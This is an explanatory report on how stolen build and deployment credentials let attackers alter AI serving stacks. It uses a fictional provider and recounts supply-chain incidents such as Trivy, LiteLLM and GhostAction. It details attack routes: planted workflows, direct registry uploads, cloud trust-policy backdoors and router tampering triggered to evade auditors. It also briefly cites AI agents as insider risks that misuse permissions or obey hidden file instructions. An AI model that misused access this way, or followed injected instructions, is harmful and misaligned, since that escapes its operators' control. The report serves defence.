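# How stolen build and deployment credentials can alter the code that serves AI models, and which controls limit the risk

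## How code reaches a running AI service

An AI service consists of a trained model and the software that carries users' requests to it and returns its replies. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, change only when the developer releases a new version, but the software changes far more often, sometimes many times a day. Many developers use an automated system to build each change and put it into production. That system needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove its identity to other computers. Someone who steals the right credential may be able to change what the service does without retraining the model and, in some setups, without anyone else reviewing the change.

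This risk predates AI services. The US National Security Agency and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, warned in a joint notice (2023) that software delivery systems are attractive targets and that attackers can use them to compromise the cloud services those systems deploy to. Google lists the AI version as "model deployment tampering" in its Secure AI Framework, a catalogue of risks and controls. The entry covers attackers who change a deployed model's behaviour by altering the deployment process or by breaking into the infrastructure that serves the model.

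### An example service

Linden is a fictional company that sells a chat and coding assistant, which it runs on an openly available model that its engineers have tuned. The engineers keep everything they write in one repository, a store of files that records each change and its author. This includes the gateway code, the system prompt, the filter rules, the server settings and the files that control the build. One registry holds finished software packages and the model weights. One cluster, a group of machines under common control software, handles customers' requests.

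Real providers run their services in more places. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a service that runs on three families of chip and reaches users through Anthropic's own interface and two cloud platforms. Running more copies of a service puts more credentials in more places, but code changes follow much the same path.

### From commit to production

Suppose Ana, an engineer at Linden, wants the gateway to wait longer before it gives up on a slow request. She edits a file on her laptop and records the edit as a commit, a labelled snapshot, on a side branch of the repository. Her account can write to side branches but not to the main branch, from which Linden builds its service. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,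 advises against trusting developers' own machines in the build and classes write access to a repository as high risk. It also recommends that another developer review each change before it enters the shared code. Ben, another developer at Linden, reads and approves Ana's change, and the platform that hosts the repository then merges it into the main branch.

The merge starts the continuous integration and continuous deployment (CI/CD) pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and deploys software when its code changes. The pipeline follows a workflow, a file that lists the steps to run and the permissions they get. On GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, an event such as a merge, a schedule or a manual request can start the workflow, according to its documentation. The workflow file sits in the repository next to the code, so someone who can change the code can often change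 the build instructions too.

A runner is the machine that executes a pipeline job and holds that job's credentials while the job runs. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, or customers can connect their own machines. Ana and Ben are no longer involved at this stage, and the identities that act belong to programs. Chandramouli and colleagues also count a build orchestrator among the "actors" of a supply chain. They ask that every actor prove its identity with credentials and receive permissions according to the organization's policy.

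Linden's build job reads the main branch, runs the tests and packs the gateway into a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs to run. The image is an artifact, meaning a build output that someone publishes or deploys. The job writes it to the registry under a name, such as "gateway, version 41". The artifact also has a digest, a cryptographic hash that identifies its exact contents. In many registries, anyone with write access can reassign a name to different contents, but nobody can reassign a digest, because changing even one byte of the contents produces a different digest.

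A second job then deploys the image. It holds a credential for the cluster and uses it to write one instruction, to run the gateway with the image's digest. The cluster's machines fetch the image from the registry with a read-only credential and start it. Careful operators do this in stages; Anthropic describes deploying first to small "canary" groups. When the last old copy stops, Ana's longer timeout applies to every customer. New model weights go through the same registry and the same kind of deploy job.

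| Who or what acts at Linden | What it may write | Does a second person read the change first? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's account | Side branches of the repository | No |
| The hosting platform, after Ben's approval | The main branch | Yes |
| The build job | The registry | No |
| The deploy job | The cluster's settings, including which artifact runs | No |
| The cluster's machines | Logs | No |
| An administrator's account | Repository rules, registry and cluster | No |

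A person reviews one of the six writes. The build and deploy jobs are safe only if they use the code Ben read, and nothing described so far checks that they do.

### The layers of the serving stack

The serving stack is all the software and settings between a user's request and the model's reply, including the loaded model weights. A change to any layer can alter the service, but its effect and the chance that anyone notices depend on the layer.

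A request first passes through the gateway, which checks the customer's account, and the router, which picks a server or an outside provider to handle it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the model provider, so every prompt and reply passes through it as readable text. Altered router code can copy conversations or rewrite replies. It can also limit the rewriting to requests that match a chosen keyword, tool name or request count, so an auditor who sends a limited set of test requests sees normal behaviour. The customer cannot tell from outside whether the reply is the one the model gave.

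For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 third-party routers, 28 paid and 400 free. Nine injected malicious code into traffic, two used triggers to evade detection, and 17 touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Strangers offered these routers to the public, so the counts show what someone who controls a gateway can do, not how often attackers take over an honest provider's gateway. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) cites a closer case, the LiteLLM incident, in which a supply-chain compromise put malicious code into a real gateway product's package. The same paper notes that tampering in a relay happens after the model has generated its reply. Safety training therefore cannot prevent it. If a customer uses a coding agent, the tampering can also change the customer's own repository, because a modified reply can contain file edits,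 shell commands or new dependencies (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026).

Routing faults can also affect only some users by accident. In August 2025 an error sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change later raised the share, to 16% in the worst hour. Because the routing was "sticky", users sent to a wrong server tended to be sent there again, while others saw nothing unusual. A malicious change that targeted specific accounts would produce a similarly confusing pattern of complaints.

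The next layer consists of the system prompt, which is the text an operator places before each conversation to steer the model, and runtime settings such as how long the model reasons by default. Small edits to this layer can measurably affect the service. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces part of the product's decline to one added instruction that capped the length of replies. In a later test of individual prompt lines, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Lowering the default reasoning effort had earlier led users to report that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic made both changes deliberately and misjudged them, and its API and inference layer were unaffected. An intruder who could add a single line to the system prompt could make the assistant favour a product or a political claim. xAI attributed a 2025 incident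 with its Grok chatbot to an unauthorized prompt edit of this kind.

Input and output filters block some requests before they reach the model and some replies before they reach the user. An unauthorized change can disable these filters by raising one number, the blocking threshold, so high that nothing crosses it. Most customers would see no difference because the filters rarely stopped them. The people who had been trying to get past the filters would notice, but they have little reason to report it.

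The inference engine loads the weights and computes the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Two more of Anthropic's 2025 faults occurred at this stage. A misconfiguration on one type of server occasionally gave high probability to tokens that did not belong, and some English-speaking users found Thai or Chinese characters in their answers or obvious syntax errors in their code. Separately, new token-selection code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. The weights were sound in both cases, so checking the weights alone cannot establish that the replies are sound. A deliberate change to token selection could, for instance, weaken the code the assistant writes for one named company.

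The service also loads the model's weights and any adapters, which are small files of extra weights that adjust a model to a particular task. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists stolen credentials, insiders and tampered builds among the ways an attacker can alter or replace a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a "model swap", in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. The paper treats poisoned training data as the main threat to a model's integrity, and build credentials have little to do with that threat. At Linden, however, an attacker could swap the model that customers use by writing to the registry or changing one digest in the cluster's settings.

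Logging, the last layer, involves all the others and records requests, replies and the actions of staff and programs. An intruder can add a second destination for the logs, so that a copy of each conversation leaves the company, or stop the recording, so that investigators have no logs to examine. Legitimate limits on logs can also hinder investigations. Anthropic found that its privacy controls, which restrict when engineers may look at users' conversations, made the 2025 faults harder to trace.

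### Two kinds of loss

Security engineers separate these effects by what the owner loses. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity, for an AI system, as the assurance that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure for training and inference. A disabled filter and a swapped model are losses of integrity: the service does something other than what its owner approved. Confidentiality covers the secrecy of weights, training data, user inputs and outputs, and an attacker who copies any of these breaches it. (A third property, availability, means that the service keeps running. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports about two hours of degraded service, over two incidents, after a configuration mismatch between inference servers.)

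Which defences help depends on whether an attack threatens confidentiality, through theft, or integrity, through tampering. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of a large weights file but won't stop someone from changing a line in the system prompt. A stolen credential that only permits reading threatens confidentiality, while one that permits writing code threatens integrity and usually confidentiality too, because the new code can read whatever passes through it. Banerjee and Aarne think AI security has so far given integrity less attention than confidentiality. RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering.

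### Three kinds of actor

When an outsider uses a stolen credential, the logs attribute the activity to the credential's owner. If the credential belongs to the build job, Linden's logs will show the build job writing to the registry, as it does every day. Chandramouli and colleagues list foreign adversaries, criminal organizations and activists among these outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne leave out attackers who only want money, because they argue that corrupting a model earns little compared with ransomware or theft. That may be right for secret retraining, but it is less convincing for the serving stack. One of the routers that Liu and colleagues tested drained cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had deliberately exposed.

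An insider already has access and knows where monitoring is weak. Employees may act because of a grievance or their beliefs, or on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne add senior executives, who tend to be left out of security plans but can often override controls and explain unusual access as a business need. At Linden, the obvious insider risk is the administrator, whose account can write to everything.

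The newest actor is an AI agent with access of its own, such as a coding agent that writes changes, repairs failed builds or starts deployments. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should treat AI models in high-stakes deployments as insider risks, because a model can use its legitimate permissions to harm its deployer. The memorandum is about government agencies and contractors, but an agent inside a build pipeline is in a similar position. Even without aims of its own, an agent may do harm by misreading a task or following an instruction that an attacker hid in a file it was reading. A rule that demands two approvals also gives little protection if one agent writes the change and another copy of the same agent approves it. Linden gives its coding agent the same permission as Ana, to write to side branches, but does not count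 the agent's approval.

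## Build and deployment credentials and how they are stolen

The damage a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on what it permits and how long it stays valid. The table lists six kinds of credential that a pipeline like Linden's may use. Lifetimes vary by provider and settings, so the entries describe common arrangements.

| Credential | Usual location | How long it works | What its holder can change |
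|---|---|---|---|
| Personal access token, which lets a program act as a developer's account | Developers' laptops, scripts, outside services | Until it expires or someone revokes it; often months, sometimes with no end date | Any repository the developer can write to, within the token's permissions |
| Registry publishing token | The pipeline's secret store, or a settings file on a laptop | Until it expires or someone revokes it | The packages or images it covers |
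| OIDC token, a signed statement of a job's identity | The runner's memory while the job runs | Minutes | Nothing directly; the job exchanges it for temporary access |
| Cloud role, a named set of permissions in a cloud account | The role sits in the cloud account; the runner holds temporary keys to it | The keys often last about an hour; the role stays until an administrator deletes it | Whatever the role permits, such as storage, the registry or the cluster |
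| Deployment key, which lets a deploy job into a server or cluster | The pipeline's secret store | Until someone replaces it, which may take years | Which code runs in production |
| Signing key, which marks software as its publisher's own | The secret store, or hardware that signs without exposing the key | Until its certificate expires or the issuer revokes it, often a year or more | Nothing already running; it makes other software look genuine |

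Ana's token can expose secrets, even though it looks like the least dangerous credential at Linden. It can write only to side branches, but a commit there can start a workflow, and workflows can read secrets. GitHub lets owners store secrets for one repository, for a whole organization or for a deployment environment such as production. The cloud-security company Wiz notes that a workflow an attacker plants can read any of these secrets that it references. Owners can attach approval or branch rules to an environment, which a planted workflow would then have to satisfy. Without such rules, a token that can write only to side branches may be enough to obtain the deployment key.

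### Exchanging an OIDC token for temporary access

Linden can avoid storing a cloud key if its deploy job proves its identity each time it runs, using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). An administrator first writes a trust policy in the cloud account that sets who may take on a given role. Linden's policy allows jobs that run from the main branch of its own repository.

When the deploy job starts, it requests a token from GitHub. The token is signed with GitHub's private key and lists the repository, the branch, the intended recipient and an expiry time a few minutes away. The job sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature against GitHub's public key and the details against the trust policy. If everything matches, the provider issues short-lived keys for the role, and the job uses them to deploy.

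Linden's secret store no longer holds any credential that gives access to the cloud account. Someone who finds an old log or a discarded backup gets, at most, a token that no longer works. A thief can misuse the role only during a job or shortly after it.

Malicious code inside a build or deployment job can request the job's temporary cloud credentials. The cloud provider checks which job is making the request, but it cannot distinguish the deploy step from a hostile package running in the same job. If the role permits it, the code can also use an hour of access to create longer-lasting credentials. According to TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud*, the malware in wfx-loot, a credential-stealing campaign of November 2026, could exchange OIDC tokens for temporary sessions at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Google Cloud. On AWS, it could then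 assume further roles to create long-lived keys.

A loose trust policy weakens the exchange further. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to create branches in other people's repositories. In private repositories, the owners' workflows ran on those branches and assumed AWS roles. The trust policies must have accepted branches other than the main one, since a policy that named only the main branch would have refused the requests. The cloud logs prove that these exchanges took place, but not that the attackers captured the resulting sessions. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same organization to look through its stored secrets. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) notes that Wiz did not explain where those credentials came from.

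### The main ways credentials leak

A build job usually runs a lot of code that its owner did not write. When Linden's job packs the gateway, it downloads packages by outside developers, and installing a package can run code from that package with the same access as the rest of the job. An attacker who controls a popular package can publish a malicious version that collects credentials from every job that installs it. Unless a project fixes the exact version of each dependency, its next build may install the malicious version automatically, with no change for Ben to review.

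Workflows also use ready-made steps, which GitHub calls actions, from public repositories. Many workflows refer to an action by a version tag, such as "v3". The action's owner, or anyone with the owner's credential, can move that tag to different code at any time. A commit hash, like an artifact's digest, always identifies the same contents.

In March 2026 an attacker moved 75 of the 76 version tags on a GitHub action for the security scanner Trivy, according to The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached* (2026). In May someone moved every tag of issues-helper, an action that manages issue reports. The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) reports that the tags then pointed to a commit outside the project's normal history, whose code read credentials from the runner's memory. The security company StepSecurity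 found that the May attack affected all workflows except those pinned to the full hash of a known good commit.

GitHub disabled the issues-helper repository on May 18, but it came back online on September 16 with the malicious code still in it. Workflows that used the tags could then run the code again, even though nobody had edited the workflows. SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks* notes that such workflows typically run daily or whenever someone opens an issue. Many affected repositories therefore probably ran the code within a day.

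Malware known as infostealers can bypass the pipeline by collecting saved passwords, tokens and keys directly from a developer's machine. Criminals trade these stolen credentials in bulk. McCarthy and Ramati traced the Gheist tokens, where they could, to infostealer logs and to earlier supply-chain breaches such as Trivy's. Several groups appear to hold the same stolen access. On October 6, 391 accounts renamed about 1,461 repositories to advertise pirated software, and 166 of those accounts never appeared in Gheist's activity. If an owner cleans up after one intruder but leaves the stolen token valid, another intruder may soon use it.

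Developers also publish secrets by mistake. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed credentials, counted 28.65 million new secrets written directly into public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Deleting a secret from the current version of a file helps little, because the repository's history keeps earlier versions.

The remaining risk is that an attacker uses a stolen account to edit workflows. The attacker takes a developer's token, finds each repository it gives write access to, and adds a few lines to the build instructions. The next run sends the job's secrets to the attacker. This requires no flaw in GitHub, because the account has permission to make the edit.

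The token can also come from somewhere other than the developer's own machine. StepSecurity found that GitHub had issued some of the tokens used in wfx-loot to an app from the hosting company Fly.io, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*. Connecting such an app lets it act as the developer on GitHub, and anyone who obtains the app's token can do the same.

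### OpenAI's Axios and TanStack incidents

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which malicious packages put its signing keys at risk. Both threatened the apps that customers install rather than the servers that run its models. Attackers could use the same routes, a build job and employees' computers, just as well against a serving stack.

On March 31 attackers compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that a workflow for signing the company's macOS apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. The workflow had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas, and to the material for notarization, Apple's scan of an app before distribution. With both, an attacker could have passed off a malicious program as an OpenAI app.

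OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the job loaded the certificate. The same code might have taken the certificate in a job that loaded it before installing packages. OpenAI still treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it.

The company named a misconfigured workflow as the root cause. The workflow referred to an action by a floating tag, which can be moved to another commit, instead of by a commit hash. It also lacked a minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager ignore versions published too recently, for example within the last three days. Researchers often spot malicious releases within hours or days, so a short wait avoids many of them. The wait also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

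OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Passwords and API keys were unaffected, as were the web versions and the apps for iOS, Android, Linux and Windows. The company also reviewed all notarizations under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. Among other Axios users, the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, SecurityWeek reported.

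Revoking the certificate immediately might have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps. OpenAI instead began by stopping new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would block a newly made fake unless the user overrode the warning. Customers had until May 8, about 30 days, to install versions signed with a new certificate before OpenAI fully revoked the old one. OpenAI said it would revoke it sooner if it saw any misuse.

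On May 13, five days after that deadline, OpenAI reported another breach. Attackers had put malware into packages from TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for web developers, and the malware had reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the intruders entered some of the internal code repositories the two employees could use and took "limited credential material" but no other information or code.

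Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's macOS, Windows, iOS and Android products. The company did not say whether the certificates were stolen, and it replaced them as a precaution. Anyone who can read a code repository can copy a signing certificate kept in it, and so can malware on any of their computers. Giving only a build job access to the certificate would have reduced this risk, though the Axios incident shows that such a job can also be exposed.

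OpenAI isolated the affected systems, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted its deployment workflows. It said it had found no evidence of harm to user data, production systems or intellectual property, and no misuse of the stolen credentials. It again carried out the revocation in phases, this time until June 12, and only macOS users had to update.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun rolling out a minimum release age for new packages and checks on where they came from. The two devices had not yet received these settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download. About six weeks after the first incident, OpenAI had therefore only partly fixed a weakness it knew about. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which hired an outside forensics firm each time but did not name it.

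### The GitHub campaigns of autumn 2026

Attackers reached OpenAI through packages that many other companies also used. In the autumn, several groups directly targeted very large numbers of GitHub accounts. The headline figures for these campaigns mostly count attempts, and the number of confirmed thefts is much smaller.

In the GhostAction attack, which GitGuardian found in September 2025, attackers used 327 developers' accounts to add a fake security workflow to 817 repositories. They stole 3,325 secrets, including credentials for AWS and for the package registries npm and PyPI. GitGuardian judged that 24 packages were at immediate risk of malicious releases.

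The campaign resumed on August 31, 2026. Since July 28, GitHub had required a collaborator to approve potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories before they could proceed. This stopped most of the new attempts, but the attackers still stole 26 secrets from 13 repositories, according to GitGuardian figures reported by the technology site Enter.co. In 92 cases, the attackers reused workflows they had planted the year before and pointed them at a new server. By October 5, owners had cleaned only 124 of the 772 affected repositories.

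A far larger burst came on October 8 and 9. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) reports GitGuardian's count of about 1,900 hijacked accounts and more than 30,000 targeted repositories, belonging to some 3,000 users and organizations. The attackers began with 160 earlier victims and moved on to 28,000 new repositories 20 minutes later. They sought 3,174 secrets, but nobody has published how many they took, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 3,325 secrets taken in 2025.

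Some theft probably occurred. Infosecurity Magazine reported that researchers at the security company Socket found the malicious workflow had run successfully in affected repositories. GitHub began blocking the workflow on October 9, and the attackers obtained nothing from further waves on October 10 and 12.

The October version also searched each repository's full history for cloud keys and keys to AI services, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A thief can use a stolen AI key to run the service at the key owner's expense, but not to alter the provider's software. Losing a registry token or a cloud role would be more serious for Linden. As of October 9, Socket had seen no malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust registry, resulting from the October attack.

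The affected repositories included some that had been inactive for a decade and one owned by Uber, where the hijacked account still had write access because it belonged to the project's original author. It is unclear how the attackers gained access to the accounts. The Hacker News points to stolen personal access tokens and infostealer logs, while Enter.co describes StepSecurity's similar explanation as unconfirmed. Some victims had also been attacked in 2025 or in August, which suggests that they never replaced the credentials used in those earlier attacks.

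Gheist ran alongside GhostAction from mid-September. McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 accounts. Each branch contained a workflow that wrote the repository's secrets into its own log, encoded so that GitHub's automatic masking did not recognize them. The attackers downloaded the log through GitHub and deleted the run seconds later, so there was no suspicious outside server for the victim's network to block.

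GitHub's hold stopped every public Gheist run that the two researchers checked. It does not apply to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines, where the workflows ran to completion. An AI company like Linden would keep its serving code in a private repository, so the hold would not protect it. The secrets at risk included those for deployment environments, which often give access to production systems. One variant also tried to search customers' own runners for 31 kinds of token, but McCarthy and Ramati found errors in that part of the code.

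### wfx-loot and access that survives rotation

The security company Aikido described another wave, which began on November 10, in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*. The attackers first tested whether each stolen token could write to a repository by opening a harmless-looking pull request, which is a proposal to change the code. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports Aikido's early count of 4,837 accounts and 61,764 repositories. The accounts did not own 10,431 of the repositories that received these pull requests, but had access to them as collaborators or members of an organization.

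TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that the malware ran and sent out credentials in at least 1,835 of the repositories. That is about 3% of those the attackers tested. Cybernews later reported about 1,970 confirmed runs. Both counts cover only what outsiders can see, so they leave out private repositories.

GitHub's hold on suspicious runs evidently did not stop these. The attackers most often edited a workflow that the repository already used, which may be harder to distinguish from ordinary maintenance than adding a new file. Within about a minute, they reversed the edit and deleted the run and its logs. Often the only trace was a missing number in the list of runs. Owners had left 92% of the test requests open, which Aikido took as a sign that most owners had not noticed.

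The wfx-loot malware did its most lasting damage in the cloud, where it could make changes that did not depend on any stolen secret. After a theft, an owner normally rotates the exposed secrets, which means issuing new ones and disabling the old, but rotation does not undo these changes. On AWS, the malware could rewrite a role's trust policy so that any AWS account, including the attacker's, was trusted to use the role. On Azure, it could add a federated credential, which makes Azure trust OIDC tokens from a particular repository. A workflow in the compromised repository could then sign in to Azure even after the owner had replaced every token.

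The attackers thus used the same kind of trust rule that lets a careful operator avoid storing keys. An owner who suspects such a breach has to inspect the trust policies, federated credentials and recently created keys in every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach. The owner also has to revoke the stolen GitHub token, because an intruder who can still start workflows may be able to repeat the changes.

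Earlier compromises appear to have made this campaign easier. Accounts used by GhostAction in October were significantly more likely to appear in wfx-loot. In more than 100 repositories, the attackers put the new malware in workflow files left over from GhostAction. Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns.

Aikido also judged that the attackers mainly wanted pipeline secrets. Some of their code still reached published software because the repositories they edited released new versions automatically. One release on Packagist, a PHP package registry, carried the malware, and Aikido advised treating any machine that had installed or opened that package as compromised. Two versions of a Go module also carried it, but only in a workflow file that Go does not run when it builds the module.

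### The theft of Meta's code

In the autumn of 2026, Meta disclosed that someone had used an employee's stolen credential to copy data from its GitHub repositories. Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta’s GitHub* reports that most of it was business data, including code for some of Meta's products. Personal information made up 1% of the copied data and belonged to about 1,500 people, most of them Meta employees in the United States. Staff had uploaded the personal information by accident, against company policy.

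Meta said that nobody had breached its internal systems and that the theft did not exploit a flaw in any of its products. Its investigation with GitHub found no evidence that the attackers had singled out Meta. The company did not say how the attackers stole the credential or what kind it was.

According to Meta, this was a loss of confidentiality, with no sign that anyone altered the code. But the company also rotated secrets it had found in the affected repositories. Anyone who copied those secrets while they were valid could have used them to reach other systems, with whatever permissions each secret carried. To judge how serious a code theft is, an owner therefore has to check what every secret in the copied files gave access to, as well as the stolen account's permissions.

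## How a stolen credential changes production without review

A thief can try to get a change past Ben's review at Linden, or insert one between the review and production. The table lists six ways to do this, which real attacks often combine.

| Route | Credential needed | Review it misses | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source change that gets round branch protection | An administrator's account, or the accounts of two developers | Approval by a second person | A commit on the main branch, and log entries for any rule the thief changed |
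| Edit to the workflow | A token that can write to any branch | Review of the merge, because the workflow runs first | A branch and a run record, which the thief may delete |
| Publication straight to the registry | A registry publishing token | All review of source, and the pipeline too | An artifact with no matching commit or pipeline run |
| Insertion during the build | Access to the build machine, or to something the build reuses | Review of source, which stays clean | An artifact that differs from a clean rebuild |
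| Deployment through a cloud role | An account or job that can take on the role | Review of source, and often the normal deploy job | Entries in the cloud logs under the pipeline's name |
| Change to prompts, flags or settings at run time | An account for the settings store or the cluster | Review of source; the artifact does not change | An entry in the settings history, if anyone keeps one |

### A source change that gets round branch protection

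Branch protection rules block changes to a repository until they meet conditions such as approval by a second person. A thief with only Ana's token cannot meet that condition, but a thief who also has Ben's can propose a change from one account and approve it from the other. The platform then records the proposal and the approval as coming from two people. This is plausible because one batch of infostealer data may hold tokens from several employees of the same company.

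A stolen administrator account makes it easier to merge a change without review, because GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection by default. An owner can remove the exemption, but someone with administrator rights can usually restore it, or suspend the rule, merge a change and switch the rule back on within a minute. Linden's pipeline then builds, tests and deploys the altered gateway as it would after any other change. Any later check that verifies only that the code came from the main branch will pass it.

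This route leaves more evidence than the other five. The commit enters the main branch's history, and every engineer who updates a local copy receives it. GitHub's audit log records which account merged it and whether anyone changed the rules. The author's name on the commit is much weaker evidence, because Git, the software that keeps the history, accepts any name the person committing enters. A thief can rewrite the history to remove the commit, but the copies on other engineers' laptops then no longer match the server's.

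### An edit to the workflow

A workflow planted on a side branch can run before anyone asks to merge it, so Ben has no merge request to review. The GhostAction and wfx-loot attackers used workflow edits to collect secrets. To change the service itself, a thief must also get an altered build into the registry. If Linden lets jobs on any branch use the registry token, the planted workflow can build a gateway from altered source and write it to the registry as "gateway, version 42".

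An edited workflow can also corrupt an official release. On March 19, 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP took over a service account at Aqua Security, which develops the Trivy scanner, and used it to publish a poisoned version. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a forensic account of this attack and the one that followed, reports that the commit behind the release changed only workflow files. The backdoor's files were never in Trivy's repository. During the build, a counterfeit of the standard step that fetches source code added them on the runner, and the compiler built them into the program.

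Homebrew, a package manager that compiles Trivy from the published source on its own machines, produced a clean program from the same commit. Two programs with the same version number and source behaved differently depending on who built them. A reviewer who read only Trivy's program code would have found nothing wrong, because the evidence was in the workflow, where a changed reference to a standard step can look like routine maintenance.

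### Publication straight to the registry: Trivy and LiteLLM

The poisoned scanner gave TeamPCP credentials from other projects that ran it. Trend Micro points out that scanners are unusually valuable targets because they need broad read access to whatever they scan, including settings files and the runner's memory. LiteLLM, one of the projects that used Trivy, is an open-source gateway that lets an application reach many companies' models through one interface. Developers install it as a Python library or run it as a server in front of their models.

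In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain what went wrong on the company's side. All the steps of its pipeline shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing releases as long-lived secrets. The pipeline also installed the scanner Trivy without locking it to a specific version, and ran it where it could read the publishing token, though it had no reason to publish anything. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that the security-test job could access, including cloud keys, database addresses and keys to the AI services that LiteLLM connects to.

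Accounts of the theft differ on which build system was involved, partly because many projects run Trivy as a GitHub action. Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on CircleCI, a commercial pipeline service, and Boost Security found no use of Trivy's action in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows. The theft did not require a breach of CircleCI, and CircleCI's *Reminder* (2026), a notice to customers, says the company investigated its own infrastructure and found no evidence of compromise.

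How the token leaked is less certain. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised copy of Trivy ran during the scan and read the secrets. But the CircleCI runs that Boost Security sampled between March 19 and 24 had all installed the previous, clean version. The compromised copy may have arrived another way, for example in a container image or as a file a developer downloaded. Trivy remains the most likely origin, and the registry also names it in its account, but nobody has publicly identified the machine or the session.

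On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggests they bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. Boost Security found no matching release tags on GitHub, and LiteLLM found no malicious code on its main branch. PyPI accepted the uploads because the credentials were valid. Code review could not have stopped the uploads because the attackers never proposed a change to the repository.

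The missing source was also the clearest sign that something was wrong. The repository is public, so anyone could have looked for a matching commit on March 24 and found none. In a later audit, LiteLLM compared the contents of its 20 previous PyPI releases with the corresponding commits, and all of them matched.

#### How long the releases were available

Published figures for the exposure range from about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM, to more than five hours. *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the registry that imposed the quarantine, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload. The longest figure runs from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages. LiteLLM uses that window to tell customers whether they need to check their systems.

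PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes fits the other evidence best. A researcher opened a public warning on GitHub at 11:48 UTC, about half an hour after a 40-minute window would have closed. PyPI also recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the two releases, which is nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, or about 780 a minute over 2 hours and 32 minutes. All versions of LiteLLM together normally reach about 1,700 a minute. PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version.

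The exposure might have lasted longer if the malware had not had a bug. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer, Callum McMahon, noticed the malware when his computer ran out of memory. The code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and it also started Python, so copies multiplied until the machine froze. McMahon had not chosen to install LiteLLM; a plugin had pulled it in. His company, FutureSearch, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the release to PyPI.

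The attackers also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account. At 12:49 UTC they used it to close the public warning without comment, and bots flooded the discussion with 293 generic replies. A few minutes later, they used the same account to make 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes. Boost Security lists several that held customers' production deployments. An account with those rights could probably also have merged code into LiteLLM's main branch, but the attackers did not need to do this because they had a publishing token.

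#### What the payload did

LiteLLM sits in the request path of many AI services, and in version 1.82.7 the attackers put their code in the file that runs the gateway server, but the known payload stole credentials. *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), an advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists server keys, cloud tokens, database settings and cryptocurrency wallet keys among the payload's targets. The code also installed a background service disguised as system telemetry and contacted an outside server for further instructions.

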